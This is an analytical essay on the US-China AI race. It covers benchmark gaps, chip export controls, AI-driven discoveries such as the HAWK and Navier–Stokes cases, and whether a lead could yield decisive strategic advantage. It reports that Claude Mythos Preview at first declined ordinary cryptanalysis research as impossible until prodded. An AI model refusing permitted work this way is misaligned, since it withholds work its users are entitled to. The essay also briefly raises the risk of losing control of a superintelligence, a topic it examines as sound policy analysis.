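Kimi K3 caused the same disagreement on a larger scale. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the best American models at front-end coding. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that China had caught up at the frontier, as quoted in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. A week after the release, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported results on 41 tasks that involved attacking the software inside the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, which is the most serious kind of break-in, while the strongest models did so in an average of 20 tasks. A country can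 evidently be level in one skill and well behind in another, and hacking matters more than front-end coding to anyone worried about power.

The gap in ECI points doesn't convert directly into months. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points and four months since January. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate eight points would take about seven months. One likely reason for the mismatch is that the frontier rises in jumps, and the jumps in early 2026 were large. scaling01's preliminary score for Kimi K3 was 155.5, with a 90 percent interval from 153.9 to 158.2, while Fable 5 scored 160.

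Percentages are a worse way to measure the gap. The 2.7 percent gap that Stanford reported for March 2026 came from Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The best American and Chinese models were 39 Arena points apart. But the scale's zero is arbitrary, and subtracting 1,000 points from every score would roughly triple the percentage without changing anything about the models. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 39-point lead means that voters would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. News reports still use percentages. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) repeated a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6 percent for June, down from 9 percent in May, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent in October.

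Every lag in the table measures how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. scaling01 distinguishes this backward-looking gap from the forward-looking gap, which is how long China will take to reach the current American level. The two are equal if progress is steady, but the forward gap is longer if the leader has just jumped ahead. By scaling01's trend lines, Chinese models would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its release to partners. The arms-race argument is about the forward gap, since that is how long the leader would have a new capability to itself, but this gap is harder to measure because it requires a forecast.

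The measurements in the table also predate the American models released in the autumn. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could lag by up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

### Is the lead in computing power decisive?

Anthropic argues in *2028* that the United States can build a lead much longer than several months. It says that most past gains in AI came from using more computing power, and that finding better algorithms also takes chips, because it requires experiments. As AI does more of the research, whoever has more chips can also run more AI researchers. Anthropic writes that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage", and then into a lasting lead. In the model above, a shortage of chips raises *d* by slowing the follower's own research.

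On this account, Chinese labs have stayed close by getting around the rules. They smuggle chips, rent banned chips in data centres abroad and distill American models. US prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Renting is often legal, because American export law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them.

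Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has closed these routes and leads China by 12 to 24 months. In the other, it has left them open and Chinese models are a few months behind. Anthropic would gain commercially from restrictions on its Chinese competitors, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

An American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 would require a sharp change. If China was six months behind in mid-2026 and American progress continues at a steady pace, a 12-month lead two years later would require China to fall another six months behind, which means progressing at three quarters of the American pace. A 24-month lead would require China to progress at one quarter of that pace. The 12-month lead seems achievable if chips matter as much as Anthropic thinks. The 24-month lead would require controls that nearly stop Chinese progress, or an American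 acceleration that China can't share.

The main reason for doubt is that the United States has had much more computing power than China for years, yet its lead has stayed at around seven months. The government introduced broad controls on advanced chips in October 2022. If computing power were decisive, the lead should have grown since then, and it hasn't clearly done so. Anthropic answers that smuggling, renting and distillation have hidden the effect of the controls. Chhabra similarly asks where China would be without them. That may be right, and Anthropic quotes Chinese executives who call the shortage of chips a serious constraint. But the claim that the lead would grow if smuggling, renting and distillation were stopped will be hard to test while they continue.

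Chinese labs may also be getting more out of each chip. Bloomberg Intelligence says they trade some performance for efficiency, and CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than an American model of similar ability on five of seven benchmarks. Anthropic replies that these gains haven't made up for the chip shortage, and that a lab with more chips can find efficiencies too. This is again the question of how far clever methods can replace computing power, on which Whitfill and Wu's two models gave different results.

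Critics of the controls also worry that they push China to build its own chip industry. Anthropic sees little sign that this effort is working, and cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. China still can't buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. If China learned to do without them, electricity could become scarcer than chips, and China is well ahead in electricity. Chhabra told the Senate that China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times what the United States added.

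## Does a lead in AI bring control of other technologies?

Premise 3 is that a lead in AI brings control of other technologies. To control a technology, the leader has to discover it first, keep others from discovering or copying it, and produce and use it at scale. The Dutch company ASML shows how much production can matter. American and Japanese researchers did much of the early work on the extreme ultraviolet light that its best chipmaking machines use. But only ASML can build the machines, so the Dutch government can decide whether China gets any, even though the Netherlands has never led in AI.

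People who warn about losing the race tend to skip these steps. Amodei wrote in September that a lead in AI would let China "militarily dominate democracies (for example with AI-driven drones)". *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) objects that a better model doesn't supply the minerals, factories, engineers and military units that drones need. Bauschard adds that one country could have the best model for hard mathematics while the other uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals.

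### Discovering it first

Better AI makes the leader more likely to reach a discovery first, but the leader still has to look for it. Anthropic gives an example in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). When a researcher asked Claude Mythos Preview to find a better attack on AES, a widely used cipher, the model at first treated the task as impossible and wouldn't work on it. After repeated prodding, it found an attack on a weakened version of AES that was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best.

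A follower can therefore get to a discovery first in any field that the leader neglects, even if its AI is six months behind the leader's.

### Multiple discovery

Scientists often make the same discovery independently, as Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace did with natural selection. In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 such cases. The sociologist Robert Merton called them *multiples* in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963). He argued that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem. If so, whoever makes a discovery first usually gains some time, but can't stop others from eventually making it too.

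Merton had gone further in 1961, arguing in a passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science* that all discoveries are multiples in principle, even those that only one person seems to have made. This is hard to test because people close to a discovery generally stop when somebody else publishes it.

The value of a leader's head start depends on how long a rival takes to make the same discovery. Suppose each rival group capable of making it has a 5 percent chance of doing so in any given month. The leader then has a 74 percent chance of still being alone after six months if there is one such group, but only a 5 percent chance if there are ten.

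A lead in AI could change this, because Merton's explanation assumes that researchers have roughly the same tools. If a discovery requires AI that only the leader has, no rival can make it until one of them builds something comparable. The leader would then have the discovery to itself for about as many months as its rivals are behind in AI, unless someone else made it with weaker AI or none.

### The Navier–Stokes case

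The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The problem was whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The official version of the problem allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. Mathematicians often work at the same time on the related Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction.

By 2023, the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already shown that a version of the Euler equations blows up under a rough force, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The remaining task was to make the force smooth. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with him in a private capacity, did this for the Euler equations in August 2026. They used AI models from several companies, including OpenAI.

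On September 1, OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous list that includes Navier–Stokes. The rumour seems to have been a garbled account of work by Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had solved an easier problem. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the rumour prompted the company to try a new internal model on every Millennium problem that was still open. About 88 hours after the first agents started, roughly 10,000 of them working as a group had proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up under a smooth force. Quanta reports that the computing cost several million dollars.

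Buckmaster and Alpöge published their Euler result just before midnight on September 7, and OpenAI announced its proof 12 hours later. On November 20, the pair released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force. With Matei Coiculescu, they also released a proof of the same for the Euler equations, as Tao (2026) noted in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. OpenAI's agents had reached that Euler result in September, so two groups had again reached the same result.

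Merton's multiples have to be independent discoveries, and the dispute over credit is largely about whether these were. Live Science reported that Buckmaster called OpenAI's use of a smooth force "a bright red flag", because almost nobody else was taking that approach. OpenAI says that it gave separate groups of agents every version of the problem, with and without a force, and that neither its researchers nor its agents saw Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before the pair published it. It wrote that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it couldn't rule this out. OpenAI accepts that the pair were first to the Euler result with a smooth force.

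Neither side's version of events is encouraging for a leader that wants to keep its discoveries to itself. If OpenAI worked independently, two groups made the same discovery separately, and the second needed only days. If OpenAI did benefit from the pair's work, a secret escaped within weeks through a rumour or a customer's account. OpenAI itself says that an inaccurate rumour that somebody had succeeded was enough to make it start looking.

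But everyone involved was using American models at or near the frontier, so the case offers little evidence about a rival whose best model is six months behind. The same is true of a second case from November, when Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs of a 1979 conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, within hours of each other. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that the conjecture concerns which algebraic calculations are inherently hard. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, thought the two proofs used similar techniques, though Anthropic's result was slightly stronger. The discoveries may have been further apart than the publications, since a company that already has a proof can publish it as soon as a rival does.

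### HAWK and the value of a secret

Mathematicians lose little by publishing a proof, but a way of breaking a code is useful to an attacker only while people keep relying on that code.

HAWK is a scheme for digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message or website is authentic. It was a candidate for a US standard designed to withstand quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. Mythos Preview, working with one Anthropic researcher, needed about 60 hours and $100,000 worth of computing to find an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, the attack cut the expected number of operations needed to recover a secret key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

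That version was only a practice target for codebreakers. For HAWK-512, a larger version, the number of operations needed for the attack fell from 2^150 to 2^108, which is still far more than anyone can carry out, according to the security company Qtonic Quantum (2026). So even if the United States had adopted HAWK and someone had kept the attack secret, they could not have used it to forge signatures, though they would have had a weakness to build on.

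Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on July 28. The designers withdrew the scheme about 17 hours later, and the US standards agency NIST now lists it as withdrawn. They could have restored its security by doubling the key size, but HAWK's main attraction was its compactness. After the withdrawal, nobody had a reason to adopt HAWK, so the attack was practically useless to an attacker.

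The secret probably wouldn't have lasted long anyway. In *HAWK*, two Dutch-based researchers, van Gent and Pulles, had shown in 2025 that anyone who found a certain kind of hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics could halve its security, and Mythos found one. Qtonic Quantum reports that another researcher, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6, had drafted a weaker attack by July 17. On July 30, Mureau and Pellet-Mary (2026) posted *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk*, which used a different method and improved on the older attacks, though by less than Mythos had. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, said that the final step is often easier than finding the right direction.

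Researchers were therefore already close to finding HAWK's weakness. A leader in AI might gain more from breaking a code that millions of people use and few researchers are studying. Anthropic thinks many such codes have had too little scrutiny. If the leader broke one and told nobody, it could exploit the weakness until somebody else found it or noticed the attacks. Publishing the weakness would end the leader's advantage, but anyone could then attack organisations that had not yet replaced the cipher, which can take years. Anthropic also gave the US government advance copies of its research, so a government can learn of such discoveries before its rivals do.

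### Ding's theory of diffusion

Most technologies are useful only when many people produce and use them. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that *diffusion*, the spread of a technology through an economy or army after its invention, matters more than the invention itself. In his view, as Wellisz explains in *Tomorrow's Electricity* (2024), countries rise by adopting *general-purpose technologies* across many industries. Electricity is the standard example, since almost every industry has a use for it. Ding is arguing against the theory that great powers rise through what Daniel Drezner, quoted by the Foundation for American Innovation, calls a "near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors".

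Ding's evidence comes from three industrial revolutions. In the first, Britain pulled ahead by spreading machinery through many trades, helped by a large supply of mechanics who could build and adapt it. In the second, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy by bringing machine tools and interchangeable parts into one industry after another. In the third, Wellisz recalls that Japan did so well in consumer electronics and semiconductors that American officials in the 1980s feared it would overtake the United States. It never did, and Ding's explanation is that American businesses adopted computers more widely. In each case, Ding gives much of the credit to institutions that trained large numbers of ordinary engineers.

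If Ding is right, a country could slow its development of frontier AI and still grow more powerful by getting existing AI into its factories, hospitals and offices. Getting a new model six months late would matter much less than taking ten years longer to put it to use. Ding also told The Wire China that the United States is better than China at getting important technologies into wide use, which would make an American slowdown less damaging than people usually assume.

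But three cases aren't many, and invention is hard to separate from diffusion in them, since Britain, for example, invented many of the machines that it spread. The theory is also about economic growth over decades, so it can't rule out that a single weapon, held by a country for a year, would decide a war.

The most serious problem is that AI might speed up diffusion. Past technologies spread slowly in part because people had to learn new skills and reorganise their work. A capable AI could redesign a factory, write the software for it and instruct the staff, so the country with the best AI might also become the fastest adopter. It would still need new equipment and managers willing to change, but Ding's history would be a poor guide to how long adoption takes.

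### Most technologies weren't races

Scott Alexander reached a similar conclusion with a simpler argument in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, written when GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest main model. Alexander writes that Thomas Edison got rich from electricity, but the balance of power didn't change, and every developed country now has electricity. He says the same of cars and computers. Karl Benz and Henry Ford made fortunes, but Toyota is now as important as the companies they founded.

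Alexander treats nuclear weapons as an exception because a country either has them or doesn't. When the United States built stealth bombers, its enemies had slightly less stealthy planes, but they had nothing comparable when it built nuclear weapons. He thinks AI is usually more like the bomber, since a country two years behind has slightly worse AI and can advance by stealing or copying. This would change if an AI improved itself so quickly that the leader gained thousands of years' worth of technology almost overnight. In that case, he doubts anyone could keep the AI doing what they wanted.

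Alexander is right that people want it both ways. Someone who dismisses the dangers of AI because it is an ordinary technology can't also claim that coming second would be a catastrophe. But his two cases leave out the large middle ground between a slight gap and an overnight leap. As the previous section showed, if capability doubles every month, a six-month lead makes the leader 64 times as capable. A leader might be able to do a lot with that advantage.

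His examples are also less comforting than they sound. Every developed country has electricity partly because countries without it don't count as developed. Industrial countries conquered much of the world before their technology spread there. And each example involves only one technology, whereas under premise 1 the leader's AI would produce all of them.

### What a leader would need

Someone who accepts this history can still reply that no earlier leader had anything like advanced AI. Edison had one laboratory, whereas a country with millions of AI systems doing research could work on every field at once, keep the results secret, and use AI to build the factories as well as develop the ideas. This is the best case for premise 3, but it depends on several assumptions all being true.

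The leader would need more computing power than anyone has now to search every field at once. OpenAI started on all the open Millennium problems but moved agents off the others when Navier–Stokes began to look promising. The leader would also have to check what it found. Mythos took a week to develop its attack on AES, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it worked. AI may take over much of the checking, but in most sciences checking still requires experiments.

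A technology is hard to keep secret when it is used at scale. A company can hide how it makes a drug, but it can't sell the drug without revealing that it exists, and rivals can buy it and analyze it. Patents don't solve this, because an inventor has to publish the invention to get a patent, and a hostile government can ignore the patent. A factory also has suppliers and thousands of workers, any of whom might leak the secret. If AI and robots ran the factory, fewer people would know, so secrecy becomes more plausible as production is automated.

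Production can lengthen the leader's advantage or cancel it. The time that the leader has a technology to itself is

time alone = discovery lead + rival's building time − leader's building time

where the discovery lead is how long after the leader the rival discovers or copies the technology. The table uses invented numbers.

| Case | Discovery lead | Leader's building time | Rival's building time | Leader has it alone for |
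|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to build | 6 months | None | None | 6 months |
| Both build at the same speed | 6 months | 4 years | 4 years | 6 months |
| Rival builds faster | 6 months | 4 years | 3 years | Never, as the rival finishes 6 months earlier |
| AI speeds up the leader's building | 6 months | 1 year | 4 years | 3.5 years |
| The same, with better secrecy | 3 years | 1 year | 4 years | 6 years |

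In the third row, the leader makes the discovery but its rival gets the technology first. This is a real possibility for the United States with any technology that needs a lot of new factories and power stations, because China has been adding generating capacity much faster.

The reply depends on the fourth row, which holds only if the rival can't also use AI to build faster. If the rival's AI is six months behind, the rival will be able to build faster six months after the leader can. The rival's building time then also falls to a year, and the leader's time as the only one with the technology goes back to six months. For that time to be longer, the leader's lead in AI has to be long compared with the time it takes to build things, or the rival has to lack something else, such as robots or raw materials. The last row also requires the leader to use the technology for two years without the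 rival working out how to make it.

Improvements to AI itself fit the conditions best. The leader can use them inside its own data centres, where no customer can study them, and they help it make further discoveries. Codebreaking and software vulnerabilities also fit well, because they require no manufacturing and attackers want secrecy. Better ways of analysing data from equipment that an army already owns might fit well too. If AI could pick out submarines in existing sonar recordings, the leader could start using it within days, and its rivals might not find out until a war.

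A lead in AI could bring control of some physical technologies if making them required a machine that only the leader knew how to build, as the most advanced chips require ASML's lithography machines. It is less likely to bring control of reactors, batteries and most medicines, because these take years to test and build and have to be sold or installed in the open, where a rival can learn from them. China could discover a new kind of battery six months after the leader and still be the first to make a million of them.

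## Could the leader turn its advantage into lasting dominance?

A six-month lead is temporary unless the leader can use it to stop everyone else from ever catching up. To do that, the leader would need the power to dominate the world, which Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) calls a decisive strategic advantage. A country could have such an advantage and choose not to use it.

Bostrom thinks a single project might achieve lasting dominance because a fast *takeoff*, his term for the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, would probably put one project far ahead of the rest. Suppose two projects are six months apart. If takeoff lasts two weeks, the first project has superintelligence more than five months before the second one's takeoff begins. If takeoff lasts ten years, both projects spend nearly all of that time at similar stages, and others can copy them or join in,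 so no project is likely to get far ahead.

Chinese models were four to eight months behind American ones in mid-2026, so a takeoff would have to finish within months for one country to have superintelligence while the other did not. The leader would then still have to turn a superintelligence in a data centre into power over a nuclear-armed country before that country caught up or reacted.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the claim in *Situational Awareness*, an essay series published in June 2024. He wrote that superintelligence would give a military advantage perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons, and that those who had it would "wield complete dominance over those who don't" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, *The Manhattan Trap*, 2024). He argued that the United States should therefore build a healthy lead, use part of it to work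 on safety if necessary, and negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. That autumn, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. At about the same time, Amodei wrote of "robust military superiority" for democracies, which *Counter considerations on AI arms races* treats as another name for Bostrom's idea.

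Analysts have since become more cautious. *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Washington think tank CNAS, covers ways AGI might reduce the influence of Washington or Beijing as well as ways it might increase it. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, the research organisation RAND lists whether a decisive advantage is possible among five big uncertainties, along with how close the danger is and whether countries can restrain themselves. RAND recommends a "Freedom of Action" strategy, in which the United States spends money now to keep its options open. It would build tools for verifying agreements, learn more about AI development at home and abroad, overhaul its security agencies and prepare emergency plans. RAND also considers seven other strategies. One of them, dominance, makes sense only if a decisive advantage is achievable and the United States can keep it.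 Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks American policy is closest to another of the seven, accelerating and trusting markets to produce safety along the way.

*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* suggests useful questions to ask about any proposed route to dominance, including what materials it requires, how long it would take and what could counter it.

### Disabling a rival's nuclear weapons

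A country with nuclear weapons can destroy some of an attacker's cities even while losing a war. Katzke and Futerman therefore say AI would provide a decisive military advantage only if it could remove this threat. Aschenbrenner thought it could, by finding hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers or by greatly improving missile defence.

The political scientist James Fearon argues against this in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). The attacker has to destroy practically every weapon before the rival can use it, or intercept practically every weapon afterwards. Suppose the rival has 200 weapons in separate places and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently. On average two survive, and the chance that none survives is only 13 percent. The attacker needs a success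 rate of about 99.97 percent against each weapon to have a 95 percent chance of destroying them all. The same arithmetic applies to a missile shield facing 200 incoming warheads.

AI could help a lot with finding the weapons. But the attack would also depend on thousands of sensors, missiles and other devices working as intended the first time, in an operation that nobody can rehearse. Fearon doesn't see how even AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success. The rival could make the attack harder by using decoys or moving its weapons at random. If missile defence became nearly perfect, the rival could send bombs by underwater drone or smuggle them into the attacker's country in advance. Russia has already developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of its worries about American missile defence.

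A cyberattack might disable all 200 weapons through a single weakness in the system that controls them. Fearon replies that the effect would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the rival's government before the rival recovered. Countries already keep much of their nuclear equipment disconnected from outside networks and could isolate it more strictly.

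How quickly the leader could gain dominance depends on the method. A leader with much better AI might prepare a cyberattack in days or weeks. Tracking every submarine might require new sensors across whole oceans, and a missile shield would require a great many interceptors, so either system would probably take years to build. The rival would see much of that construction and could spend the same years on countermeasures.

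Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think Fearon is too dismissive. Fearon doubts that it is useful to try to define something people cannot yet conceive of, and they answer that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. People wondering whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. That is a good reason not to rule out such disarmament, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to plan on it. A government that attacked would risk its own cities, so it would need to be almost certain of success.

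### Outgrowing everyone else

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how a country might outgrow its rivals without attacking them. Its economy might become so much larger than everyone else's that rivals no longer matter.

When two economies grow at the same steady percentage rate, their relative sizes never change. But if AI and robots can do all the work, an economy can turn its output into more workers, who produce more output, and growth may speed up as the economy gets bigger. Forethought illustrates this with the equation

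*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is the economy's starting size, *k* is a constant and *t* is time in years. At any moment the growth rate is *k* times the current size, so the bigger economy always grows faster. The table shows a world in which the leader starts with 60 percent of output and grows at 6 percent a year, while everyone else together starts with 40 percent and grows at 4 percent.

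| Year | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

Nearly all of the leader's gain comes at the end of this period. If both growth rates started ten times as high, the leader would reach 93 percent in 1.6 years. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

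The leader in the table starts with more than half of world output, and its dominance depends on that. The United States has about a quarter, so if it cut itself off, the other countries could trade with one another and outgrow it. Forethought thinks AI could raise the American share to about 70 percent, based on an analogy with Britain's rise during the Industrial Revolution. The United States could also act with its allies, since together they already produce more than half. Either way, the leader would have to do without some imports for a while. The United States alone, for instance, would have to reproduce ASML's lithography machines before it could make advanced chips.

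Forethought worries most about the objection that other countries can copy the leader's technology. The leader has to discover each technology, whereas the others can buy a robot and take it apart. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are there. If German workers used American AI to learn how to build better robots in German factories, those robots would be in Germany, and the next generation they built might be too. To stop this, the US government would have to block sales that made its own companies and citizens richer. Forethought concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading.

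One comment on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that leaks would mostly stop once AI did all the research, because there would be no human researchers to bribe or hire. In that case, even a small country might outgrow the rest of the world if it had a long enough head start and nobody attacked it or imposed a severe trade embargo. This is plausible for research, but customers could still learn about the technology by taking apart the robots they buy.

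A country could also win this contest without gaining control of any other country. Fearon points out that North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 percent of America's population, yet its nuclear weapons protect it from invasion, and American wealth hasn't persuaded it to give them up. A China with 1 percent of world output would have far less influence than it has now, but it could still destroy American cities. The leader might eventually be rich enough to build defences that the poorer country's nuclear weapons couldn't overcome, and then this route would become a slower way of disabling those weapons.

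### Keeping a rival from building its own AI

The leader could also try to stop its rivals from ever building comparable AI. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes a scenario in which a country automates AI research and turns a small lead into a large one. It then uses its better AI to interfere with its adversaries' AI development, which gives it time to build an economic, industrial and eventually military advantage. Export controls on chips are a mild form of interference. More aggressive forms include corrupting a rival's training runs and damaging its data centres or power supply.

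The leader would have to find the rival's important AI sites, including hidden ones, and damage them faster than the rival could repair them, for as long as it wanted to be the only one with advanced AI. Iran, for example, replaced about a thousand centrifuges wrecked by Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, and carried on enriching uranium. A rival could defend its AI programme by dispersing its data centres, putting some underground and keeping copies of its models offline.

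A rival could also retaliate against sabotage. Fearon compares war between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the side willing to run the greater risk of nuclear war can prevail even if its army is weaker. A government that expected to lose its independence for good would accept a very high risk. The leader would therefore want to keep its sabotage mild or secret enough to avoid a war, which would also limit how much damage the sabotage could do.

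Of the three routes, a cyberattack best suits a lead of only a few months, because it requires little construction. But a single attack that sets a rival back three months only adds three months to the lead. To make the advantage permanent, the leader would have to use the extra time to complete one of the slower routes.

A country could try to suppress rival AI programmes without leading in AI itself. Clark describes a strategy that RAND calls "Deterrence", in which the United States would halt its own most advanced development and use every kind of national power to prevent foreign programmes, destroying them if necessary. If the United States could safely suppress a Chinese programme, it would therefore have an alternative to racing China.

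### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was once the only country with a weapon that looked decisive. It tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union didn't test one until August 1949. That four-year lead is several times as long as any estimate of the current American lead in AI.

The American nuclear monopoly had little effect on Soviet behaviour. Joseph Stalin tightened Soviet control over Eastern Europe, communists took over Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. The United States sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but it overcame the blockade by flying in food and coal for almost a year. The Soviet Union also rejected the Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed in 1946. Under the plan, an international authority would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities everywhere, and the United States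 would have given up its bombs once the controls were working. American bombs may have deterred Stalin from going further, such as shooting down the planes supplying Berlin, but there is no way to be sure.

The United States could in principle have attacked the Soviet Union before it had an atomic bomb. A few prominent people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, favoured threatening war to force the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic weapons. President Harry Truman's government never adopted the idea, partly on moral grounds, since a surprise attack would have killed huge numbers of civilians in a country that had recently been an ally.

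The United States also faced practical obstacles. It had only nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 the year after that. It kept them in pieces, and a team of 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one. In May 1949, a committee of American officers estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but wouldn't by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet army might meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe.

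American officials overestimated how long their nuclear monopoly would last. In July 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency judged that the Soviet Union would most likely have an atomic bomb in mid-1953. The Soviets tested one eight weeks later, and its design closely followed an American bomb that spies had described to Moscow.

Some of these obstacles might not apply to AI. Atomic bombs were scarce because making plutonium and enriched uranium was slow, whereas a leader can copy software in minutes and run as many copies as its chips allow. A superintelligence might also find a way to win without killing millions of people, which would remove much of the moral objection. But the United States didn't try to secure lasting dominance under Truman even though its opponent had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and China has hundreds.

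Threats are also less useful when carrying them out would be a disaster for the country making them. Henry Kissinger made this point in 1957 about the threat of all-out nuclear war. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, recalls this as the central problem of American strategy in that period. An AI leader that could destroy a rival but not disarm it would have the same problem.

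### What the rival would do in the meantime

If a government believes that whoever gets superintelligence first will dominate everyone else for good, and it is losing the race, it has to act before the leader gets there. Karl Mueller of RAND, in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, considers preventive attack the path to war most relevant to an AI race. The attacker could use missiles, hackers, saboteurs or assassins against targets such as data centres, chip factories, power stations, the models and the people who build them.

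Katzke and Futerman turn this into a dilemma for the leader. If the rival can spy on the project successfully, it can copy the work and keep up, so the leader gains no decisive advantage. If it can't, it has reason to attack. They see three possible ways out:

- The rival might not realise how important superintelligence is. But then it isn't racing, and the leader doesn't need to race either.
- The leader might hide how close it is. That would be difficult, because a project of this size uses enormous amounts of electricity and equipment, and even the Manhattan Project leaked.
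- The rival might hold off because it thinks it can still win. But then the race is very close, and the leader has no time to spare for safety.

Racing also risks losing control of the AI and concentrating power at home. *The Manhattan Trap* concludes that the assumptions people use to justify a race also make it self-defeating. If racing is that dangerous, each side does better by holding back as long as the other does too. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with payoffs of 10 for each side if both hold back and 1 for each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country races only if it expects its rival to race.

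But a government can accept all this and still race, as another of their examples shows. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese domination. If the government considers those outcomes equally bad, it will build. The example leaves out war. If building also raised the risk of an equally disastrous war by more than ten percentage points, holding back would be the better choice.

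The argument that racing is self-defeating works only against people who make the strongest claim about winning. Someone who wants the United States to stay ahead for ordinary commercial and military reasons isn't threatening China's survival, so China has much less reason to attack. But American officials sometimes make the stronger claim. When Bessent says that "there is no day after tomorrow" if Beijing wins, a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the same is true for China if Washington wins.

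Even then, a rival's attack is far from certain. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. Mueller adds that China might be content to follow closely if its leaders believed they could put AGI to better use than the United States could. They would then want to spy on American labs rather than destroy them. But Rendall and colleagues also note that the United States risked nuclear war over a shift in the balance of power during the Cuban missile crisis. They think an attack would be most likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. An AI race would also make the existing dispute over Taiwan more dangerous, because much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from there.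 Katzke and Futerman describe a war game about such a race in which players who had fallen behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

Fearon may be right that AI won't make nuclear weapons useless, but Mueller notes that stability depends on what leaders believe about it, so a false belief could be enough to start a war. Sarah Kreps, also writing in the collection, thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when neither side knows what the other has. She concludes that a faster and more open race might be safer than a long and murky one. But a country trying to win a decisive advantage has every reason to be secretive.

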